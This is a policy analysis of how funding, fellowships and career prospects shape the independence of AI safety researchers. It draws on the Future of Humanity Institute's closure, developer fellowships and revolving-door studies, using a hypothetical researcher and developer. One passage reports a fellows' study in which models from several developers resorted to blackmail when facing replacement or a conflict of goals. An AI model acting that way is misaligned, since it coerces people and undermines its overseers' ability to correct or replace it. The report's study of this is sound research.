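FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, but at first they had limited choice of subject. The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and Amlin paid for research on whether insurers' use of the same models could cause many insurers to fail together. Sandberg says that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They also felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. After 2014, larger and less restricted grants let them form their own teams and choose most of their subjects.

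Three books and reports show how they used this freedom:

- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began in 2009 as one chapter of a book about existential risk. The chapter kept growing until it became a book about how AI more capable than people might escape human control. It was a bestseller and persuaded many people outside universities to take the danger seriously.
- Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that much AI safety research wrongly assumed that advanced AI would act like a single agent with its own goals. Companies might instead build many separate AI services. Bostrom's book had helped to popularise the assumption that Drexler attacked, so FHI's researchers could evidently disagree with their director.
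- Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compared the main threats to humanity's survival for general readers. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations.

Bostrom and Ord might have written their books elsewhere, but an ordinary philosophy department would have been less likely to let a junior academic spend years on such subjects. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objected to the way it divided dangers into separate categories, such as AI and pandemics, instead of studying the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk at another think tank, gave FHI more credit for backing up its public claims with research.

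### From the freeze to closure

FHI's researchers wanted to hire quickly and work with people outside the university, but the Faculty's procedures were slow. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an FHI administrator counted 308 emails needed to get the money into the institute's account. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018.

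In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. It sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiations, and Open Philanthropy's grants list includes $3.1 million for research scholars in 2021. But FHI could not reliably replace people who left. Because most contracts lasted only two or three years, a complete freeze would have emptied most of the institute by 2023 without any dismissals. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

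FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the Faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

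In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email Bostrom had sent in 1996. He published it himself, with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. They could not get answers about FHI's future, because the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, as the director. In August investigators told him they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

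Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One of them, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, heard in March 2024 that FHI was closing, when a university IT worker came to ask for his computer back. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

### Who was to blame

Oxford has said little about its reasons. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. Yet within four months it announced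 a new AI laboratory in the same Faculty, with different staff, so it had not lost interest in AI.

Many former staff believed the Faculty wanted to strangle FHI. The Faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so most of the detailed evidence comes from people who lost their institute and had reason to blame the university.

Some of them also blame FHI. Sandberg admits that it did not work hard enough at university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. He also thinks it kept its informal habits too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once ran its administration, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough describes were small. Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and FHI forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the Faculty to pay the bills.

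The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the Philosophy Faculty, studied some of the same questions in a more conventional way and was still open when Ough wrote about FHI's closure. So the Faculty could work with an institute of this kind, though perhaps only if its research looked more like ordinary philosophy. Bostrom's management probably made closure more likely, but the Faculty's power over hiring let it wind FHI down.

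### Why the money did not help

Donors could pay for posts at FHI, but only Oxford could create and renew them, because the researchers were university employees. Some of the money from the 2018 grant depended on recruiting staff, so a hiring freeze could stop FHI from receiving new money as well as from spending what it had.

The university could also prevent FHI from accepting a gift. In 2020 the researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for a larger version that would warn the world about a second wave. But the money would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford. The university's rules made it too difficult to accept, and FHI never expanded the project.

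Open Philanthropy later bypassed Oxford by giving $400,000 for FHI's administration through a separate charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. FHI could use the grant to pay for office work, but not to renew researchers' contracts with the university.

An endowment would not have solved this, because Oxford would still have controlled FHI's appointments even if Martin had given it enough capital to last forever. Princeton University could similarly keep William Claytor out of the well-funded Institute for Advanced Study in the 1930s. FHI's senior staff discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, but they suspected the Philosophy Faculty of blocking the move to Physics and were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later wished that he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures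 were accumulating.

There is no sign that an AI developer asked Oxford to close FHI, or that the Faculty objected to its findings about AI. But a university that wanted to silence a critic could use the same methods. If Ines worked there and Halden was one of its donors, the university could delay approving her grant, freeze hiring and let her contract run out. It could then announce that it had reviewed its research structures. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether Halden was involved.

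Wallsten's 2026 proposal avoids this danger by making the institute a separate organisation. A group that wanted a university's name, students and libraries could instead negotiate a written agreement before any money arrived. The agreement should let the group make its own appointments and oblige the university to honour every contract to its end. To close the group, the university should have to give at least a year's notice and let the researchers take the unspent money with them. Few universities would like these terms, but a donor offering £13 million would be in a good position to ask for them.

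### Where the researchers went

Some of FHI's work survived because people had already taken it elsewhere. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation now among the best known in its field. While at FHI, Katja Grace led a survey of AI experts, and AI Impacts, a separate project, ran follow-ups in 2022 and 2023.

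By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, a younger FHI researcher, were working at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that is not part of the university. Sandberg had joined a research institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, had co-founded a company that was trying to build safe AI.

Ough writes that dozens of FHI's alumni now work at leading AI developers, think tanks and government agencies, but he does not say how many joined developers. Some of those who did were prominent. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Jan Leike went from FHI to OpenAI, where he led research on making AI do what people intend, and then to Anthropic. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. So Ines would have seen respected colleagues join developers, in a field with few other employers, while her own contract was running out.

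### Friendly relations with developers

FHI's researchers knew the leaders of AI companies well. Soon after co-founding DeepMind, Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's 2011 conference, and he later visited its offices. Sam Altman, the future head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Elon Musk donated £1 million for research on AI in 2015, as Cherwell reported, and helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

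FHI researchers also worked directly with AI developers' staff. In 2016 Armstrong published a paper with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind on how to build AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later co-founders of Anthropic, co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) does not seem to have published much, if any, criticism of particular companies. It lists nearly 70 of its most important books and papers, and none has a developer's name in the title. The list is only a selection, and a title doesn't reveal everything in a paper, but Sandberg's account of FHI's AI research doesn't mention any study of a particular company's behavior either.

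Its researchers did criticise the industry in general terms. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to show that teams competing to build powerful AI first have a reason to hurry and neglect safety if the winner takes everything. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues later proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Either idea could be awkward for a developer, but neither involved accusing one of wrongdoing.

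Timing explains part of this. For most of FHI's life, developers had few products and had made few detailed safety promises. In 2023, when FHI had few staff left, developers started publishing policies like the one Halden broke. Bostrom and his colleagues also wanted to persuade developers to take AI risk seriously, which is easier when relations are friendly. Their contacts and career prospects may have discouraged criticism too, but none of the former staff Ough quotes complained of this.

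Like the economists who advised the Rockefeller Foundation in 1914, FHI's researchers used their freedom to study other things. A donor who wants reports like Ines's would have to look for people who already want to investigate companies, and give them longer contracts than FHI did.

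## Fixed-term fellowships for AI safety researchers

Several organisations already pay AI safety researchers for a fixed term without asking them to teach, though for less time than FHI did. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) run fellowships of their own. MATS, the nonprofit training programme, is moving to three cohorts a year. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offers a longer fellowship in New York. The main terms are:

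| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Money for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | A monthly stipend | Credits for using OpenAI's models, and other support |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |
| Schmidt Sciences Fellow in Residence | 12 to 18 months | $150,000 a year | Up to $50,000 in total |

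Anthropic pays its fellows at a rate of about $200,000 a year, more than Schmidt Sciences does, but a fellow who finishes after four months has earned about $67,000 and needs another job.

### Fellowships run by developers

Anthropic began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows in March 2025. It offered them $2,100 a week to work for six months without officially becoming employees. The company has since shortened the term and nearly doubled the stipend. By Anthropic's latest count, more than 200 people have taken part.

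Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. The work must fit the company's research priorities. Fellows mostly use openly available models and other outside tools, so they depend little on Anthropic's private records.

Some of the results are unflattering to developers. In one project, fellows gave 16 leading models control of email accounts in simulated companies. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. But the project examined models rather than Anthropic's conduct, and Anthropic had chosen to support it. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic had skipped a promised safety test would first have to persuade a mentor at Anthropic to take on the project.

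Anthropic wants its fellows to publish. In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, it said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and it now says that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. The figure may be lower only because recent fellows have not finished or because Anthropic now counts differently. The company does not say in its announcements whether it can delay a paper or ask for changes.

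The fellowship is also a route to a job. Anthropic looks for people who "would be interested in a full-time role" there, and tells applicants that strong work may show they are a good fit, though it doesn't guarantee an offer. It made offers to over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts, and now reports that over 35% of past fellows have joined. If that share applied to all 200 fellows, at least 70 would have joined, though the real number is probably somewhat lower because the 200 may include current fellows. The programme is still clearly an important source of Anthropic's safety staff, since four developers combined had only about 110 safety researchers, according to the 2025 headcount of the field.

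OpenAI describes its fellowship as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research". Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors but have no access to the company's internal systems. They must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or a dataset. In its announcement, OpenAI neither claims a right to review their papers nor promises not to. The first fellows are still at work, so nobody yet knows how many OpenAI will hire.

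OpenAI publicised the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, dates and offices in a few hours, though the timing may look like damage control.

If Ines were a fellow at Halden, the company would pay her, choose most of the projects and might well hire her at the end. She could do useful technical work there, but it would be hard for her to report that the company had broken its safety policy. Company fellowships exist to train researchers and find recruits, so this isn't a failure on their part, but a donor who wants to fund critics can't rely on them.

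### Fellowships run by philanthropies and nonprofits

Schmidt Sciences offers the longest of the four fellowships, to people who have recently finished a doctorate in AI or computer science. Fellows spend only part of their time on their own research. Schmidt Sciences says they spend the rest helping it give away money, which includes judging research proposals and designing new grant programmes. This work may help them find a job later, because they get to know universities and nonprofits that could employ them. They can also keep an academic post while they are in New York.

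The research must fit the philanthropy's priorities. *Fellow in Residence, AI Institute* lists AI for scientific discovery, AI's effect on jobs, ways for AI agents to work together, and hardware that could help verify how people use AI. None of these clearly covers a study of whether Halden keeps its promises. Schmidt's fortune also came from Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind. A fellow who wanted to criticise Google DeepMind would want to know how much of the parent company's stock the donors still hold.

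MATS matches its fellows with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The choice of mentor probably affects a fellow's independence a great deal. If Ines worked under someone at Redwood, her mentor could recommend her for jobs outside the developers and would have less reason to steer her away from Halden. But ten weeks would barely be enough to finish one report, and she would have to start looking for work almost at once.

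Most people who complete these programmes stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, including the evaluator Apollo Research. An earlier MATS survey found three alumni working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful). Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model.

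*Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were still in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, and 11% had gone on to another fellowship. The author collected the names from LinkedIn, sorted them using AI tools and personal judgement, and warned that the results are only a rough guide. The sample includes just 218 of MATS's alumni. As one reader pointed out, people who have left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile, which would make the 80% too high.

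These figures don't show how many alumni joined AI developers, so we can't fairly compare them with Anthropic's 35%. Alumni counted as "still in AI safety" could work at Anthropic or at a nonprofit that criticizes AI developers.

Fellows may also share office space with the companies they might criticise. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides a workspace for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows. It also runs its own five-month fellowship in Berkeley, Astra, which pays about $8,000 a month. *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026) reports that 80% of the first cohort found full-time jobs in AI safety. An Astra fellow who criticised Anthropic or OpenAI would be relying on a host that works with both. There is no evidence that Constellation has discouraged such criticism, and its contacts with the companies probably help its fellows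 find work.

### The Buterin pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of FHI's former funders, has tried to make developers less attractive as future employers. Its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, named after a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. According to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a postdoctoral fellow at a university in the United States, Britain or Canada gets $80,000 a year, and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing.

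In return, fellows accept that if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing, they must give half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on. The condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, and makes no exception for their safety teams. Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows* sets out the same condition for doctoral fellows.

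FLI gives two reasons. It wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and it believes that people who move from its fellowship to such a company do more harm than good. Only the first concerns independence. If Halden campaigned for strong regulation, Ines could join it without giving up anything, but she would have just as much reason to be lenient toward it before she joined.

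The pledge reduces a developer's financial appeal but does not always eliminate it. Suppose a nonprofit offers Ines $150,000 a year and Halden offers $400,000. After giving away half, she would have $200,000 before tax at Halden, $50,000 more than at the nonprofit. The nonprofit would pay better only if Halden offered less than $300,000. She might also want to work at Halden for other reasons, such as its models and computers.

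FLI might have trouble enforcing the pledge, even though a court could treat it as an ordinary contract because the fellow receives a fellowship in return. FLI loses no money when a fellow fails to give to charity, and a fellow could refuse to agree on which charity to support. California, where several of the listed companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that restrain people from taking a job. A fellow could argue that having to give up half their pay is such a restraint, though it doesn't forbid them from taking the job.

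The wording sets a deadline for taking the job but no end date for the donations. Taken literally, it would require someone who joined Halden after 23 months to keep giving for as long as they worked there, while someone who waited until month 25 would owe nothing. Employees may also be unable to hand over shares on time, as many Anthropic employees currently are. FLI describes no penalty and no way to check a fellow's pay. It probably relies mostly on fellows' consciences and the embarrassment of breaking a promise in a small field.

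The pledge is most likely to put off people who expect to work on a developer's safety team, people with debts or families to support, and people who disagree with FLI about these companies. Those who accept may already have decided against working for a developer, in which case the pledge would help FLI find independent people without making anyone more independent. That could still be useful to a donor, because it is hard to tell from an application whether someone hopes to work for Halden. But the pledge could also produce a group of fellows who share FLI's opinions and seldom question them.

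FLI is not accepting applications in autumn 2026. It is reassessing the programme and has given no date for a return. It did not say that the pledge was the reason.

### How an approaching end date could soften criticism

Suppose Ines has a three-year fellowship and discovers in month 4 that Halden released its model before finishing the tests. If her report offends Halden, she has more than two years to do other work, meet other employers and let the quarrel fade. If she makes the same discovery in month 32, she may already have applied to Halden, and could put off the report until after her interview.

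De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, which investigators or whistleblowers can expose. The prospect of a future job can influence people without such an agreement, because they can see whom companies have hired before and follow the customs of the industry. An institute could therefore ban improper agreements with developers and still have researchers who were lenient toward those developers.

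The prospect of a job could also have the opposite effect. If employers want people who are good at finding problems, Ines has a reason to write a thorough report and make sure everyone reads it. Economists have tested both possibilities by studying people who judged firms and later went to work for them or their representatives.

### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether to grant patent applications. Many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file those applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who judged them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

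The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each specialised unit, so examiners cannot simply pick easy cases from firms they like. The economists could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms. They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

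The examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them but didn't. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near each examiner's eventual employer, since most people care where they work. Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms in the same postal district as that employer. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and weaker in recessions, which suggests that the prospect of a job motivated it.

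Good applications might instead have led an examiner to approve them, admire the firm and later join it. To test this, the economists used the location of each examiner's old university, which was fixed before any of these decisions and helped predict where the examiner would go next. Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, but those who stayed did not. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, so they were probably worse on average.

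AI safety researchers should take the examiners' leniency towards possible employers seriously. If Ines behaved the same way, she might go easy on every developer that was hiring, and promising never to join Halden would not stop her from favouring its competitors. The effect might be strong now, because developers are recruiting heavily and pay far more than most nonprofits.

The effect would probably differ in size for Ines, however. Examiners make many small decisions that their busy supervisors rarely overturn and few outsiders notice. Ines would publish a few reports that other researchers could check, so an obvious favour to Halden might damage her reputation. But an examiner has to rule on the applications that arrive, whereas Ines can quietly avoid a subject, which the study could not measure.

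### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and their analysts sometimes go to work for companies they rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared those analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If an analyst became more generous before leaving and the other agencies did not, an improvement in the company's finances was unlikely to be the reason.

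The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between ratings. Cornaggia and colleagues found no inflation in the analysts' ratings of other companies, whereas the patent examiners were lenient more widely. This may be because rival agencies' ratings made the analysts' favours easier to spot.

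In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the economist Elisabeth Kempf argues that it's unclear from theory alone whether the prospect of a job at an investment bank makes ratings better or worse. A bank might hire analysts in return for favours, or because they are accurate. Her study found that analysts who later joined banks were more accurate overall. On average, they did no worse when rating their future employers, but ProMarket reports that ratings of the future employer's securities began to deteriorate in an analyst's last year at the rating agency Moody's.

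This evidence is the most relevant to the worry about an approaching end date, although most of these analysts had ordinary jobs and could choose when to leave. A fellow knows the end date from the beginning and may start to worry about it sooner. A fellowship of four months or a year falls entirely within the last year before the fellow leaves.

Ratings also resemble Ines's work in that outsiders can compare both with other people's judgements and with later events. If several organisations checked whether developers kept their promises, readers could notice if one organisation was always kinder to Halden. Few researchers do such checks now, so Ines might have no rival to catch her if she favoured Halden.

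### SEC lawyers

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, often leave for private firms that defend companies against the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had joined private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

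The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. On average, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and did about the same on the other two measures.

The lawyers who joined firms that specialised in SEC cases had been tougher. Those who joined a firm more specialised than three-quarters of the others had cases with 28% higher damages than those who joined a firm of median specialisation. Their cases also had a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance that the SEC would charge the chief executive. Such firms may want lawyers who have shown they can win, so being tough may help a lawyer get hired. Some of the lawyers may simply have been more able, though the economists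 controlled for law school and experience.

DeHaan and colleagues also found signs of leniency. Lawyers who joined specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, near senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Those firms may have valued connections more than toughness. The researchers could not see cases the SEC never brought. They looked for indirect signs of leniency in high-profile cases, which the SEC would have found harder to drop, but found none.

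These lawyers went to work for law firms, not for the companies they had accused. A law firm can admire a lawyer who beat a rival firm's client, or even its own, and profit from that lawyer's skill in the next case. Halden would have less reason to admire Ines for reporting that it had broken its own policy. The SEC result therefore applies better to jobs at an independent evaluator, a regulator or perhaps a competing developer than to jobs at Halden.

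It may also apply to some technical criticism. Developers need people who can find weaknesses in their models, and Anthropic's fellows have worked on defences against people who trick models into giving dangerous answers. If Ines found a new way to trick Halden's model, the company might well offer her a job. A report about the nine days would only require her to compare two dates, and it would show that she was willing to embarrass an employer. A fellowship that leads to developer jobs could therefore encourage researchers to expose flaws in models but discourage them from exposing company misconduct.

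Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the jobs involved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that moves between government and industry can do harm at one agency and good at another. An AI safety institute would need to ask which employers usually hire its researchers and what those employers want from them.

### Longer terms, another job, a paid year or a pledge

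A longer term gives researchers more time before they have to please another employer. If the problem is concentrated in the last year, as it was among Kempf's analysts, it would affect all of a one-year fellowship, a third of a three-year one and a seventh of a seven-year one. Evidence on the Howard Hughes institute suggests that longer terms also make bolder research easier, but the problem would remain in the final year. An institute could ask researchers to publish their most awkward findings early, but it can't control when Halden breaks its promises, and that may happen in a researcher's final year.

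A guaranteed job to return to would help more, because Ines would not have to impress Halden. Most of the Institute for Advanced Study's tenured visitors have this guarantee from their universities. Schmidt Sciences lets its fellows keep academic posts, and a new institute could also recruit government scientists on leave. These arrangements would cost the institute little, since another employer would pay the long-term salary. But relatively few AI safety researchers have such posts, and the guarantee protects their independence only to the extent that the employer is independent. If Halden lent one of its own staff to the institute and promised to take them back, the guarantee would give that person more reason to please Halden.

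For everyone else, an institute could pay a year's salary after the term ends, a smaller version of Janelia's transitional funding. With money for 12 years of salary, it could offer four people three years each, or three people three years each plus a paid year afterwards. The institute would have to pay Ines whatever it thought of her last report.

A paid year removes the pressure to find a job quickly, but Halden's salary may still tempt her. A pledge addresses that temptation, and FLI's version covers much of the industry. But it has a drawback that the other remedies avoid. The SEC study suggests that the hope of a better job can make people work harder and judge more strictly, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that limits on later employment can keep talented people away. In a field this small, an institute that required a pledge might lose many of its best applicants.

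The institute could combine the two by paying for the extra year only while a researcher did not work for a developer. This would be far easier to enforce than FLI's pledge, because the institute could stop paying someone who joined Halden instead of pursuing them for half their salary. It would also deter applicants less, since they would lose a benefit but owe nothing. But if the extra year were worth $150,000 and Halden offered $400,000, Ines might still take the job.

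The institute should also check the work of anyone who leaves for a developer. Since 2010, American law has required credit-rating agencies to do something similar when an analyst joins a company whose debt they helped to rate. Another researcher could reread everything Ines wrote about Halden in her final year and publish a correction if she had been too kind. The check should also cover her notes and abandoned drafts, because she might have favoured Halden by leaving a report unfinished.

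## Funds that pool money from several developers

A researcher on a fellowship at a developer is paid by that developer alone. A pooled fund takes money from several donors and awards it under rules that no single donor sets. Suppose Halden contributes a fifth of such a fund, and rival developers, governments and charities contribute the rest. If Ines publishes her report and Halden withdraws in anger, the fund loses a fifth of its money. The nonprofit that got 40% of its budget directly from Halden would lose twice that share.

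A pool and an endowment both protect researchers when one donor leaves, but only an endowment keeps paying after every donor has left. Pooling also helps only if the donors want different things. If Halden and its rivals would all dislike the same finding, a researcher who depends on all of them may be no freer than one who depends on Halden alone.

### How sponsors affect results

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable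 overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

The sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments fairly, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, a problem that the usual checks of a study's methods would not have revealed.

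Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. But nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. That could explain some of the favourable results, but it would not explain why the conclusions went further than the results. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers on side effects, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

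The gap was much wider in research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After allowing for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of that conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 476, but even a 16-fold difference would be very large.

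The tobacco industry may have sought out people who already doubted the danger, instead of changing anyone's mind. Policymakers who relied on these people's reviews would have been misled either way. Pooling the companies' money would not have helped, because every tobacco company wanted passive smoking to be found harmless. A drug company, by contrast, mostly wants its own product to look good, and its competitors would be happy to see that product fail.

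### Industry money in AI research

Recent large studies of AI research measure which models researchers use and how often others cite them, but not whether the researchers' conclusions suit their funders. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to extract the funders from each paper's acknowledgements and to sort the papers by whether they only mentioned a model, ran one unchanged, or built on one.

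Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Papers whose authors had received hardware or time on a shared supercomputer were more likely to use them. This is only an association, and scientists who already want to use a company's closed model have a reason to apply for its credits. The study also groups charities such as Open Philanthropy with companies as private funders, and nearly half the papers had no identified funder.

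Still, the result suggests how a gift of computing can turn into access dependence. If Ines spends Halden's credits on experiments with Halden's closed model, others can repeat her work only while Halden offers that model. If she used an open-weight model instead, they could keep a copy.

Company funding also seems to bring attention, or at least to go with it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies picked better researchers or gave them more computing power. The paper also cites an earlier finding, closer to Ines's work, that 59% of papers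 on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

A company can influence research without asking anyone to change a word. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) points out that it can support scientists whose subjects and methods tend to produce results it likes. Even if they are all honest, the published research as a whole will lean the company's way. So who chooses a pooled fund's projects matters at least as much as who pays for them.

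None of these studies tested whether the bias disappears when several companies pool their money. Research on air pollution gives the best reason to think it can.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, has studied the effects of air pollution on health since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up, and each paid about half of its core costs. The EPA regulated carmakers, and neither side trusted the other's research. HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, whom President Nixon had fired as Watergate special prosecutor, so neither side could easily accuse him of yielding to pressure.

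HEI divides the work among three groups:

- The board of directors has no ties to the sponsors. It oversees the institute and appoints the scientists on the two committees.
- The Research Committee invites proposals, chooses among them and supervises the studies.
- The Review Committee, which has different members and no part in choosing studies, judges the finished work. HEI publishes its commentary together with the study.

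The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research separated the people who managed the money from the people who chose the research. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) also separates the people who choose a study from those who judge it, because anyone who backed a project has some reason to want it to look successful. Its sponsors can suggest subjects but don't pick the investigators. HEI publishes results whether or not the sponsors like them, and it does not recommend regulations.

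Its hardest test began with the Harvard Six Cities study. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one of American Cancer Society volunteers, when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups that opposed the limits demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because the researchers had promised to keep participants' medical details confidential.

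Harvard instead asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and gave it access to the confidential records. The team checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. Then it tested whether the result held under different statistical models and after accounting for other possible explanations, such as income and climate.

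Krewski and colleagues reported in 2000 that the difference in death rates was 28%, almost the same as Harvard's 26%. For the Cancer Society study they found 18%, compared with 17% in the original. The link was weaker among people with more education, and sulphur dioxide seemed to matter as well as fine particles. But the main finding held up, and it was much harder to attack after a body partly funded by carmakers had confirmed it.

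HEI could do this partly because its sponsors wanted opposite things. If carmakers had pressed the institute to soften the report, the EPA would have had good reason to object, and carmakers would have had good reason to object to any pressure from the EPA. Carmakers also couldn't escape the EPA by leaving HEI, since American law lets the agency limit the emissions of every new car. They would have faced the same regulator with less trusted evidence.

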